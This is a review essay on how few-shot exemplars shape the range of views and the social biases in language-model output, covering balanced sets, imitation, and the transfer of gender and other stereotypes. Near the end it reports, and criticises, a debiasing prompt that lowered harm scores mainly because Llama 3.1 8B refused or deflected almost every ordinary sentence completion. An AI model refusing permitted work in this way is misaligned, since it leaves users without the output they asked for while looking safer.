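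The formula fitted better when older flips counted slightly less than recent ones, a mild recency bias. The GPT-3 result was far more extreme. Leaving the prior aside, the last of four exemplars can outweigh the previous three only if each exemplar loses nearly half its weight whenever another follows.

Larger models may break the formula differently. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Smaller models often moved too little in response to the flips, while larger ones frequently moved too far and became overconfident. A single value of s would not describe both, so a user would have to find the right mix for each model by trial and error.

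### Tests of balanced and skewed sets

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, studied how well models predict people's survey answers from their personal details. One question, from a US travel survey, asked how a person had made a trip and offered ten options. Option 2 made up 82.38% of the simulated answers when every exemplar chose it, 80.01% with random exemplars, and 57.76% when no exemplar chose it. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two small Llama 3 models, but doesn't specify which model or models produced these figures.

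The exemplars clearly affected the answers, but option 2 remained the majority answer even when none of the exemplars contained it. If these prompts held five exemplars, as the study's other few-shot prompts did, the simple formula gives an s of about 15 and a prior share of about 77% for option 2. It also implies that about nine in ten of the random exemplars had option 2 as their answer, which would explain why random selection gave nearly the same result as using only option 2 exemplars.

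The researchers recommend balanced exemplars but report no result for a balanced set. The formula would predict a share of about 50% with one exemplar for each of the ten options. This would correct the skew only if the target were an equal split. If most real trips used option 2, as the random exemplars suggest, balancing would make the simulated survey less accurate.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, directly tested whether exemplars can remove a known bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (trained it further on a specific task) with 200 examples in which one label always came with short texts and the other with long texts. The model became less accurate on texts whose length didn't match the pattern. Adding 16 randomly chosen exemplars to the prompt essentially undid this bias, while adding a compensating set of 16 that reversed the pattern gave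 the model the opposite bias.

Random exemplars did better than compensating ones here, perhaps because s was small. Under the formula, a neutral set is enough when s is small, and a compensating set overshoots. A bias learned from 200 examples is probably far weaker than one from pre-training or from training on human preferences, so the success may not extend to the skews that users encounter.

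The same study shows a weakness in balancing by label. All of its length-biased prompts held equal numbers of each label, yet the models still learned to associate length with the answer. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough. The effect typically grew with more exemplars. A user who balances four frames but writes longer humanitarian exemplars than economic ones may also be teaching the model to associate length with frame.

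Xu and colleagues found a comparable problem with demographic groups when they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether skin lesions photographed on light and dark skin were malignant. When malignancy was more common among the exemplars from one group, the models predicted it more often for new patients from that group. The difference between groups reached 30 percentage points. A set of exemplars can therefore have the right mix of malignant and benign cases overall and still be skewed within each group.

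The researchers then gave both groups in the exemplars the same malignancy rate as the test images. GPT-4o, which had shown almost no difference between the groups without exemplars, began to predict malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with a difference of around 20 points in the same direction, and the exemplars reduced it only modestly. On chest X-rays, neither model showed much difference between men and women, with or without exemplars. Balanced exemplars can therefore leave most of a skew in place or introduce a new one.

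The results of Li and colleagues seem more favourable at first. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, eight exemplars and asked it to diagnose glaucoma. For each attribute, the table gives the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Selection | Gender | Race | Ethnicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 5.14 | 11.33 | 13.18 | 9.88 |
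| Random | 4.14 | 5.56 | 8.53 | 6.08 |
| Similarity | 3.21 | 4.15 | 15.03 | 7.46 |
| Clustering | 1.81 | 3.63 | 12.70 | 6.05 |
| Balanced | 3.73 | 7.09 | 6.42 | 5.75 |

The balanced method has the lowest average, 4.13 points below using no exemplars, but random exemplars already lower the average by 3.80 points. The balanced method also did worse than clustering on both gender and race. Elsewhere the paper gives different results for the same method with eight exemplars, including a race gap of 4.15 instead of 7.09, so its 0.33-point lead over random exemplars means little.

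Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.67 between the imbalance of an exemplar set and the accuracy gap. This suggests that imbalance may contribute to the gap, but ethnicity was the most unbalanced attribute, and its smallest groups have few patients. Measured accuracy is noisy for small groups, which tends to widen the gap whatever the exemplars contain.

The most recent test shows that exemplars may shift a model's output more in one direction than in the other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge another model's answers to questions about videos from two datasets. The judge saw four marked answers as exemplars and accepted or rejected each answer it was given. The answers to be judged stayed the same throughout, and human annotators judged them too. The figures below are the judge's acceptance rate minus the human rate,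 in percentage points.

| Accepted : rejected among exemplars | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 : 2, first set | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 : 2, second set | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 : 1 | +29.5 | +19.5 |

When most of the answers in the exemplars were accepted, the judge became far too lenient, but when most were rejected, its judgments barely changed. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so accepted exemplars add to the bias while rejected ones must first cancel it. But the balanced results show no such bias, and they did not record the probabilities that would test this explanation. They also had only one skewed set in each direction, and the lenient set contained a different mix of question types. In a separate test, however, the judge accepted answers less often with a single rejected exemplar than with a single accepted one,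 which makes the labels a likelier cause than the question types.

The simple formula cannot reproduce this pattern. It predicts equal shifts in both directions, and with four exemplars it caps the difference between a 3:1 set and a 2:2 set at 25 points, less than the 31 points on NExT-QA. The formula probably fails because the judge always gives the more likely verdict. If the judge assigns "yes" a 45% chance for many answers, raising that chance slightly past 50% flips all of those verdicts, while lowering it changes none.

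Balanced exemplars kept the number of answers the judge accepted close to the number humans accepted, but the judge still often disagreed with humans on individual answers. With one balanced set on NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 40 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 42, so the errors almost cancelled out in the total.

### From labels to open-ended text

All these tests of balance count labels or choices. In a classification prompt, the user balances what the model must produce, such as the word "negative" or an option number. An exemplar that makes an economic argument about an airport runway doesn't contain the word "economic", so the model has to recognise the frame from the argument, apply it to immigration, and ignore the exemplar's length and phrasing.

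An essay can also use several frames, whereas a label is a single answer. A balanced set of exemplars might therefore widen the range of frames within each essay or across essays, and a count of frames alone would not show which.

Sampling could make a model respond to exemplars more gradually than the AI judge did. A classifier that always gives the most probable label can switch abruptly from one label to another, while a model that samples its text should use a frame more often as that frame becomes more probable. But a frame depends on many tokens, and an early choice of words can commit the rest of the essay to it. The formula might therefore fit open-ended text better or worse than it fits labels.

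The 2021 research on GPT-3 included a task without a fixed list of labels, in which the model completed factual sentences such as "Obama was born in". The model repeated an answer from one of its four exemplars 50.2% of the time, though the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time. Each answer was a single token, so the result is weak evidence of whether balancing works across topic frames in longer writing.

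## The case that exemplars narrow output because models imitate them

GPT-3's repetition of answers from its prompt is a simple case of a wider problem. After several exemplars, the most likely continuation is another text of the same kind, so a user who adds exemplars to get a wider range of views may get more of the views already in the exemplars.

### How imitation concentrates the output

One account of in-context learning treats the exemplars as samples from an unknown source. The model in effect estimates what kind of source produced them, then continues as that source would. Suppose, as an invented example, that it considers two kinds of writer equally likely. A narrow writer uses the economic frame 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the legal, security and humanitarian frames. A broad writer uses all four equally often. Because the two start out equally likely, Bayes'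 rule gives:

P(narrow | exemplars) = P(exemplars | narrow) / [P(exemplars | narrow) + P(exemplars | broad)]

If a narrow writer produces economic texts 90% of the time and a broad writer 25% of the time, the probability of three economic exemplars is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the narrow writer and 0.25³ = 0.016 under the broad one. If both writers were equally likely at first, these exemplars make the narrow writer 98% likely and raise the chance that the next text is economic from 57.5% to 89%. With one economic, one legal and one humanitarian exemplar instead, the narrow writer is only 6% likely and the chance that the next text is economic falls to 29%.

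The security frame's share also rises in that second case, from 14% to 24%, although no exemplar uses it. Under the earlier counting formula for balanced sets, a frame missing from the exemplars can only lose share. If models infer the source of the exemplars, a varied set could bring out views it doesn't contain, while a set of similar exemplars would suppress them.

The same inference applies to every feature the exemplars share, so the three runway sentences suggest a writer who has broad interests but uses one sentence pattern. GPT-4 tends to write roughly ten opinions after an exemplar that contains ten, which fits this account.

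Another explanation is that parts of the network copy more directly, finding an earlier passage that resembles the current one and reproducing what followed it. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes copying from applying a rule. A prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows the ending for "big, one" and asks for "big, many" on the new word "wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 open models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did not.

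The researchers also trained a small model with a penalty on the attention that favoured copying. The model stopped attending to the closest ending but still never produced the correct word. Preventing imitation may not be enough to produce a missing view, though solving a puzzle with one right answer is very different from writing an essay.

### Copying form and copying ideas

Models copy most directly when an exemplar closely matches the request. *Z-ICL* (2022) reports that in classification, a model tends to give a new text the label of the most similar exemplar, whether or not that label is right. In *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (2024), models tended to copy a reply from the exemplars when the exemplars repeated the conversation the models had to continue. For a request about immigration, exemplars about a runway are probably less likely to be copied than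 exemplars about immigration.

Models seem to copy short runs of words from their examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) compared generated texts with the examples they were based on. A generated text was more likely to share a short run of words with an example than two of the examples were with each other, but less likely to share a long passage.

A model can also imitate how conventional the exemplars are without repeating any of their ideas. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) put example metaphors into prompts that asked for new ones. The answers followed a fixed "nostalgia is a ..." pattern more consistently than answers to a basic prompt did, and they converged more on the same images. But for the time metaphor, none of the exemplars' images became dominant. Common exemplars led to more convergent answers, and less conventional ones led to more varied answers.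 By analogy, four well-worn arguments about a runway could lead the model to give its own well-worn arguments about immigration, which a check for copied sentences would miss.

Some prompts instruct the model to imitate the form of the exemplars but not their ideas. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to take only style, grammar and fluency from the exemplars and not to reuse their entities, events or other content. A user who wants varied views needs almost the opposite, because the model should imitate the variety of ideas in the exemplars.

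### Six successful product ideas

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's product ideas with and without exemplars. The researchers randomly drew 200 ideas from those of 50 MBA students, who in 2021 had proposed physical products for college students that would sell for $50 or less. A 2023 version of GPT-4 then wrote 100 ideas from the same brief, ten at a time. It wrote another 100 from a prompt that also contained six highly rated ideas from a separate group of students, described as "well received ideas for inspiration". To limit repetition in long runs, the researchers gave the model summaries of its earlier ideas and told it to write different ones.

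About 20 people rated each idea on how likely they would be to buy the product, and a separate panel rated novelty. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between ideas in the same pool, so a lower figure means more variety.

| Measure | Students | GPT-4, no exemplars | GPT-4, six exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
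| Novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Similarity | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The exemplars may have improved quality, though the rise in purchase intent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). They made no clear difference to novelty (p = 0.43). Similarity rose significantly (p = 0.036), but by only 0.014, about 7% of the gap between the students and GPT-4 with exemplars. The choice of model mattered far more, as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, scored 0.244 without exemplars.

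The researchers checked by hand that none of the ideas was a lightly edited exemplar. They also had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in the same style. After the rewriting, the gap in similarity between GPT-4 and the students was 0.154 without exemplars and 0.186 with them. The difference between the two GPT-4 pools grew from 0.014 to 0.032, which suggests that the exemplars made the ideas themselves more alike and not just the wording.

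This is modest evidence of narrowing. The model generated each idea with its earlier ones in context, so the 100 ideas in a pool were not independent, and the result is probably less certain than the significance test implies. The study also used only one set of exemplars, chosen for quality. Six ideas chosen to differ from one another might have broadened the output instead.

Research on people also has mixed results. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes "fixation", in which early ideas or examples constrain later ones. It cites experiments in which product developers who saw existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas, and one in which people borrowed from examples after being told not to. Terwiesch and colleagues cite other experiments in which a diverse set of examples made people's ideas more novel.

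### Related and unrelated context

If models imitate whatever is in the prompt, the range of their answers should depend on how that material relates to the task. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues asked four open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Qwen3 30B and QwQ 32B) for 20 alternative uses for each of six household objects, such as a fork. Except in the baseline, each request included a short factual text that the model had to use, with a new text for every answer. The texts described the object itself, similar things (a pitchfork, for example), the least similar things in a dictionary database, or things drawn at random from that database.

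| Context | Categories of use | Word overlap between answers | Judged novelty (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0.203 | 69.0 |
| The object itself | 9.8 | 0.268 | 80.8 |
| Similar things | 9.3 | 0.248 | 81.6 |
| Unrelated things | 12.4 | 0.300 | 81.1 |
| Random things | 8.7 | 0.232 | 85.4 |

Only unrelated facts significantly changed the number of categories, raising it by about a third. The small drops with similar and random things could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence on this measure that any kind of context reduced the range. However, word overlap rose significantly with facts about the object and with unrelated facts, even though the unrelated facts also produced more categories.

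The way the researchers counted categories may explain part of this. They grouped answers by their words, so an unusual noun could be enough to create a new category. Given a text about Friesian horses, one model suggested using a fork to tease out tangles in a Friesian's hair. The horse comes from the prompt, and using a fork as a comb is less original than the wording makes it seem.

The result for random context is harder to explain. A random dictionary entry will usually have little to do with a fork, so random and unrelated context should have similar effects, but random context scored 8.7 and unrelated context scored 12.4. Distance from the topic therefore doesn't reliably predict what widens the range. The texts were also facts rather than worked examples, and the prompt told the model to use them. The experiment shows how readily models take content from a prompt, but not whether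 they would imitate exemplars as much. The novelty scores deserve less weight than the other measures because the four models that wrote the answers also judged them.

### Earlier stories as examples to avoid

Text in a prompt can also serve as an example of what not to write. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested this with 44 story prompts from Reddit and human stories of 200 to 300 words. A judge compared a reference story with two others on the same prompt and picked the one closer to it in theme, events and outcome. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge picked another story by the same model over a competing one. Without special instructions, self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models, compared with 30.8% for human writers.

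In the sequential experiment, models took turns writing stories on the same prompt. Each saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models in its group, and had to make its own as different as possible. One group consisted of the recent and capable models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model's stories became less similar to each other, but mostly still resembled each other more than they resembled other models' stories. Stories by models also remained far closer to one another than to human stories.

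This may be because the models imitated the earlier stories despite the instruction to differ from them, or because the models had a narrow prior to begin with. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no group that saw the earlier stories without that instruction. The measure also records only which of two stories is closer, so the scores might have changed little if every model's stories had moved equally far apart. A small trained model made these judgments and agreed with human annotators 77% of the time.

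Earlier text can also make later output more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's product ideas were more alike when it wrote each one in a fresh session, without its earlier ideas in the prompt, than when it wrote many per session (average similarity 0.548 versus 0.321). *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* reports a similar benefit from writing twenty training texts in one prompt. The purpose of the text in the prompt evidently matters, since models move away from ideas already listed but imitate exemplars.

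Deng and colleagues nevertheless found signs of fixation within a session. They asked GPT-4o and 99 people for ten fitness products each and sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and product type. Both GPT-4o and the people added about 1.02 new categories per idea, out of a possible three. This suggests that GPT-4o was no more prone to repeat itself within a list than people were, but the rate does not isolate the influence of earlier ideas, because some repetition is inevitable with nine or ten categories in each dimension.

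### Whether a better set would avoid the problem

Supporters of exemplars can reply that imitation is harmful only if the exemplars are poorly chosen. On this account, similar exemplars narrow the output and dissimilar ones widen it, so the user should use fewer exemplars, vary them more or change them often. Researchers have tested each remedy to some extent, but mostly on other tasks.

The evidence for using fewer exemplars is mixed. Lists of opinions became less varied when Hayati and colleagues increased the exemplars from one to five, but generated biographies became more varied with more exemplars. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that exemplars usually brought the language of generated texts only slightly closer to that of human texts. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model imitated spoken English, one exemplar worked better than two or three. That is a single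 case, and the paper measured closeness to human language rather than range of views.

Dissimilar exemplars have better support. Besides the metaphor results, *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared exemplars chosen for varied embeddings with random exemplars and with none. Texts written from the varied set were the closest to real data. For training a classifier, each was about 0.9 times as useful as a real text, and nearly 60% more useful than texts from the other two methods. This is good evidence that the choice of exemplars matters, but the study measured resemblance to real data and usefulness for training, and a text can do well on both without adding a new view.

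Shorter text might also give a model less to imitate. Deng and colleagues reduced fixation by having the model list brief titles, revise them to be more different, and only then write full ideas. The finding held on two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Either the brevity or the instruction to differ could be responsible, and the method limits the influence of the model's own ideas, not that of exemplars. An easy extension would be to test exemplars that give a one-line argument instead of a full paragraph.

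Imitation can add variety if the exemplars change with each call. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) drew three random exemplars for each text it generated, noting that a fixed set might reduce diversity. Its conclusions were the same with fixed exemplars, but they concerned how well models performed after training on the texts. Each text also started from its own passage of evidence, which would have kept the content varied even with fixed exemplars.

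## The case that exemplars leave the underlying bias in place

Exemplars don't change a model's weights, so any bias that comes from training returns once the exemplars are gone. Researchers disagree about whether the bias also survives while the exemplars are in the prompt, either in a weaker form or hidden by answers that avoid the question. Most of the evidence comes from fixed-answer tests of gender and other social stereotypes, where researchers can compare the same model with and without exemplars.

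### Selection bias and bias transfer

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured gender bias in four open models before and after prompting. They used WinoBias, the pronoun test on which GPT-3 had done better with balanced exemplars than with lopsided ones. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions one occupation held mostly by men and one held mostly by women. Half of the sentences have a male pronoun and half a female one. The grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to in half of all the sentences, and the researchers treat the rest as ambiguous.

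The model first continued a text, which measured its bias before prompting. It then answered a multiple-choice question that offered the two occupations and "Unknown".

Selection bias is how much the pronoun changes the model's choice. Suppose a model picks the carpenter in 80% of the relevant sentences with a male pronoun and in 30% of those with a female one. The selection bias for carpenters is then +50 points. If the figures for nurses are 25% and 70%, theirs is −45. The overall score is the average of the absolute values, 47.5. Averaging the signed values would give only 2.5, because the two strong stereotypes would nearly cancel out. A model that ignored the pronoun would score zero, but so would one that always answered "Unknown".

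The second measure is bias transfer, the correlation across 40 occupations between selection bias before and after prompting. It is close to 1 if the occupations the model most associated with men before prompting are still the ones it most associates with men afterwards.

The table gives the overall selection bias in percent. The three exemplars were one sentence that fitted a stereotype, one that contradicted a stereotype, and one whose answer was "Unknown".

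| Model | Continuing a text | Question, no exemplars | Question, three exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 25.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 27.79 | 29.15 |

Adding three exemplars changed the bias by about two points at most, and did not always reduce it. The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, with or without exemplars.

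The figure of 27.79 for Llama 3 8B, which is the baseline for the main exemplar experiment, is probably sound, but the identical figure for Mistral is probably a copying error. The paper's accuracy figures for the two models also match to the second decimal. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, repeats the match in one table but gives different accuracies for Mistral elsewhere. In those figures, Mistral is right on 99.12% of the unambiguous sentences that fit a stereotype and 86.36% of those that contradict one, a difference of 12.8 points. In the other eleven cases in the table above, this difference is within a point of the selection bias on unambiguous sentences. The bias reported for both models is 7.30, which fits Llama's difference of 6.9 points but not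 Mistral's.

### Twenty to 100 exemplars

Sivakumar and colleagues ran that experiment on Llama 3 8B alone. They gave it 20 to 100 exemplars adapted from a similar collection of sentences. In some sets all the answers fitted gender stereotypes, and in others they all contradicted them. Neutral sets mixed both kinds in nearly equal numbers with ambiguous sentences whose answer was "Unknown". The table shows the smallest and largest sets in which every occupation appeared equally often. Accuracy is measured only on the unambiguous sentences.

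| Exemplars | Accuracy (%) | Selection bias (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.93 | 27.79 | 0.98 |
| 20 neutral | 96.73 | 26.28 | 0.97 |
| 20 counter-stereotypical | 97.43 | 24.30 | 0.97 |
| 20 stereotypical | 97.87 | 27.08 | 0.97 |
| 100 neutral | 83.12 | 18.25 | 0.91 |
| 100 counter-stereotypical | 90.51 | 20.55 | 0.92 |
| 100 stereotypical | 96.93 | 30.64 | 0.97 |

Another set of 100 counter-stereotypical exemplars featured each occupation in proportion to Llama's own bias about it, to compensate for that bias. This set produced the lowest bias, 15.13%, with a correlation of 0.91. Although exemplars removed nearly half of the measured bias, Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the bias transfers, because the correlation never fell below 0.90.

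The exemplars that lowered bias also lowered accuracy, by 4.4 points with 100 counter-stereotypical exemplars and by 11.8 points with 100 neutral ones. The neutral sets may have taught the model to answer "Unknown" too often. That answer is wrong for an unambiguous sentence, but it lowers the selection bias because it favours neither occupation. Counting the "Unknown" answers would show how much of the fall in selection bias to 18.25% came from this. The counter-stereotypical sets contained no "Unknown" answers, so their improvement needs another explanation.

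Small sets of exemplars had very little effect. Mackraz and colleagues tried 3, 10, 20 and 30 handwritten exemplars on Llama 3 8B, and the bias stayed between about 23% and 29%. At all four sizes, the stereotypical set gave a slightly lower bias than the counter-stereotypical one. This is the opposite of the expected effect, so the differences are probably noise. On GPT-3, 16 exemplars were enough to create a large accuracy gap in either direction. The experiments also used different exemplars and measures, but exemplars do seem to change the bias of Llama 3 8B much less.

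Large sets of exemplars reduced bias even when they did not include the tested occupations. With 100 counter-stereotypical exemplars about other occupations, the bias fell to 16.77%, compared with 20.55% for exemplars about the tested occupations. The correlation was 0.90 and accuracy fell to 87.96%. This is mild evidence that exemplars on one topic can affect answers on another, although two occupations are much more alike than a runway and immigration.

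### A smaller bias with the same pattern

The two measures can disagree because a correlation ignores size. If xᵢ is the selection bias for occupation i before prompting and yᵢ the bias afterwards, the correlation is:

ρ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Halving every yᵢ halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so ρ stays the same. This invented example has three occupations:

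| Occupation | Before | Halved | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +60 | +30 | −60 |
| Writer | −10 | −5 | +10 |
| Nurse | −50 | −25 | +50 |
| Average size | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Correlation with "before" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The correlation would still be 1 if prompting removed 95% of the bias. Under the earlier counting formula for balanced sets, neutral exemplars shrink every bias by the same factor, so we would expect exemplars that work to reduce the bias without changing its pattern.

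A correlation of 0.90 is also weaker evidence of an unchanged pattern than it seems. Half of the 40 occupations are mostly male and half mostly female, so the biases form two groups on either side of zero. Suppose the groups average +40 and −40, with a standard deviation of 15 within each. If exemplars halved every bias and randomly reordered the occupations within each group, the correlation would still be about 0.88. The reported correlations therefore show mainly that the two groups remained separate.

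With the weighted set of 100 exemplars, the bias on unambiguous sentences often reversed, including for strongly stereotyped jobs such as carpenter and construction worker. On ambiguous sentences, it shrank but kept its direction. Ambiguous sentences started with a far larger bias (48.69%, against 7.30% for unambiguous ones), so they probably dominate the correlation.

The size of the bias matters more to someone relying on the answers, because it shows how much the pronoun changes them. The correlation matters when many people use the same model. If the remaining errors all follow the old stereotypes, they add up against the same groups, whereas scattered errors of the same size would partly cancel out. Similarly, a model that used an economic frame in 50% of its texts on immigration instead of 70% would have improved, even if that frame were still the most common.

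Sivakumar and colleagues report that biases about other characteristics transfer too. On questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, the correlation for Llama 3 8B without exemplars ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. With three exemplars, it rose to 0.66 for nationality and from 0.69 to 0.82 for religion. These correlations are weaker evidence than those for occupations. Age, for example, has only two groups, old and not old, so its correlation of 0.98 shows little more than that the same group came out worse both times.

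The term "underlying bias" suggests something inside the model, which none of these figures measures. The researchers also examined Mistral's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The heads linked pronouns to occupations in almost the same way whether the model saw a bare sentence or the same sentence after an instruction. This suggests that the model uses the same associations in both cases, but the comparison included no exemplars. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with their average lowered Mistral's bias when continuing a text from 34.06% to 26.95%. Neutral exemplars reduced Llama's bias by a similar amount without requiring access to the network.

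### Stating the opposite stereotype

A single sentence can shift the bias that 100 exemplars left in place. The researchers put a false generalisation before each question, such as "all flutists are men and all drummers are women", or the same claim with "most" instead of "all". The table gives the selection bias in percent, with the correlation in brackets.

| Model | No statement | "All" | "Most" |
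|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79 (0.98) | 18.05 (−0.62) | 9.33 (−0.47) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88 (0.94) | 28.96 (−0.80) | 18.12 (−0.74) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23 (0.97) | 15.48 (0.87) | 12.27 (0.58) |

The correlation turned negative in both Llama models and in Mistral. Irrelevant statements, such as the claim that all people are alive, left Llama 3 8B's bias at about 29%, so the effect depended on the statement's content.

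Llama 3 70B shows why a reversed correlation is a poor sign of success. It had the least bias to start with, but the statement about "all" members of an occupation gave it a bias nearly three times as large in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype fell from 98.99% to 83.31%. A user who looked only at the correlation would wrongly think the statement had removed the bias. Compensating exemplar sets can cause the same overshoot.

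One method produced the opposite combination. The model first answers the question with neutral placeholders in it, then answers it again with the original words. This lowered Llama 3 70B's bias to 5.98% while the correlation stayed at 0.88, which is surely the better outcome for most purposes.

### Exemplars that fix one bias and disturb another

A user may care about several biases at once, and exemplars chosen for one could affect the others. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, suggest this is one reason exemplars mostly failed in their experiment. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, to judge whether an answer was biased. In one case, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the answer names the grandson as uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't support naming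 either man, so the correct verdict is "biased" even though the answer contradicts the usual stereotype.

The researchers measured how often a model called such an answer unbiased. On BBQ, adding exemplars mostly did not lower that rate, and some models did worse with every number of exemplars tested than with none. Qwen2.5-72B improved with some numbers of exemplars, but there was no obvious way to choose the right number. Besides the conflict between categories, Liu and Chu suggest that exemplars fail because a few of them cannot cover all the forms social bias takes.

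Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment is a poor test of them. All the answers were biased, so a model that called everything biased would get a perfect score. Several models also had almost no room to improve. Without exemplars, the error rate was 0.12% for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.17% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 31.25% for Llama 3.1 8B. A better test of the conflict between categories would use exemplars about age alone and measure how judgments about religion or race change.

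In most cases, however, exemplars that all had the verdict "biased" did not lower the error rate. This is surprising because majority-label bias should have pushed the models towards that verdict. Recognising bias in someone else's answer is also a different task from writing without bias, so a model that fails at the first may still succeed at the second.

Exemplars can even enlarge a small bias. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues tested this by having models, mostly older ones such as OPT, GPT-J and Llama 2, label sentences about people's emotions as anger, fear, joy or sadness. In the most extreme case, OPT-6.7B without exemplars recognised sadness in 52% of sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men, a gap of 16 points. With one random draw of exemplars, the figures were 88% and 42%, a gap of 46 points in the other direction.

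Most draws were less harmful. For the same model, the largest gap in recognising any one emotion averaged 18 points across the random draws. Choosing exemplars more carefully improved accuracy but did not reliably prevent bad cases. On GPT-J, a method that considers both relevance and diversity raised average accuracy from 84% to 93%, but its worst gap was 28 points, against 29 for random selection. Guo and colleagues show that bias under exemplars depends partly on which ones the user picks, and that a particular set can be very unfair even when the average is good.

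### Less bias or fewer answers

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five techniques for reducing human prejudice into instructions for language models. One is to imagine a person who defies the stereotype, and another is to consider how the stereotyped person would feel. Each technique has three steps. The researchers delivered the instructions in three ways, called SHOW, TRAIN and REVISE.

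The paper describes SHOW as in-context examples, but its zero-shot version contains only the instruction to carry out the three steps. The one-shot version adds a worked response to the claim "Women are too emotional to be good leaders". The effect of an exemplar is therefore the difference between these two versions, because comparing either with the unmodified model includes the effect of the instruction. TRAIN fine-tunes the model on worked responses, and REVISE has it answer first and then rewrite its answer using the steps.

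In one test, Llama 3.1 8B completed 50 sentences from HONEST, a benchmark for hurtful completions. GPT-5.5 rated each text from 0 to 2 for stereotyping, demeaning language and unfair generalisation. The harm score is the sum of these three ratings, so it runs from 0 to 6. GPT-5.5 separately rated each text for refusal or deflection and for respectful, specific content.

| Condition | Harm | Refusal or deflection | Specificity |
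|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| SHOW, instruction only | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| SHOW, one exemplar | 0.08 | 1.94 | 0.34 |
| TRAIN | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| REVISE, no exemplar | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| TRAIN and REVISE, no exemplar | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

Harm fell by more than 90% under SHOW, but the model also almost stopped completing the sentences. In an audit of the instruction-only version, 98% of the outputs contained the step markers specified in the prompt, so the model was evidently analysing the stereotype instead of finishing the sentence. The instruction alone produced the full fall in harm, and the exemplar added nothing to it.

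A rough calculation shows that the harm score here is what one would see if the model's real answers had not improved at all. If each text was either a complete refusal or a real answer, a refusal score of 1.90 means that about 5% of the texts were real answers, compared with 95% for the unmodified model. If those answers were as harmful as before, the average harm score would be about 0.05. The observed score was 0.08, but with only 50 texts, a single one that scored 2 for both stereotyping and unfair generalisation would account for all of it.

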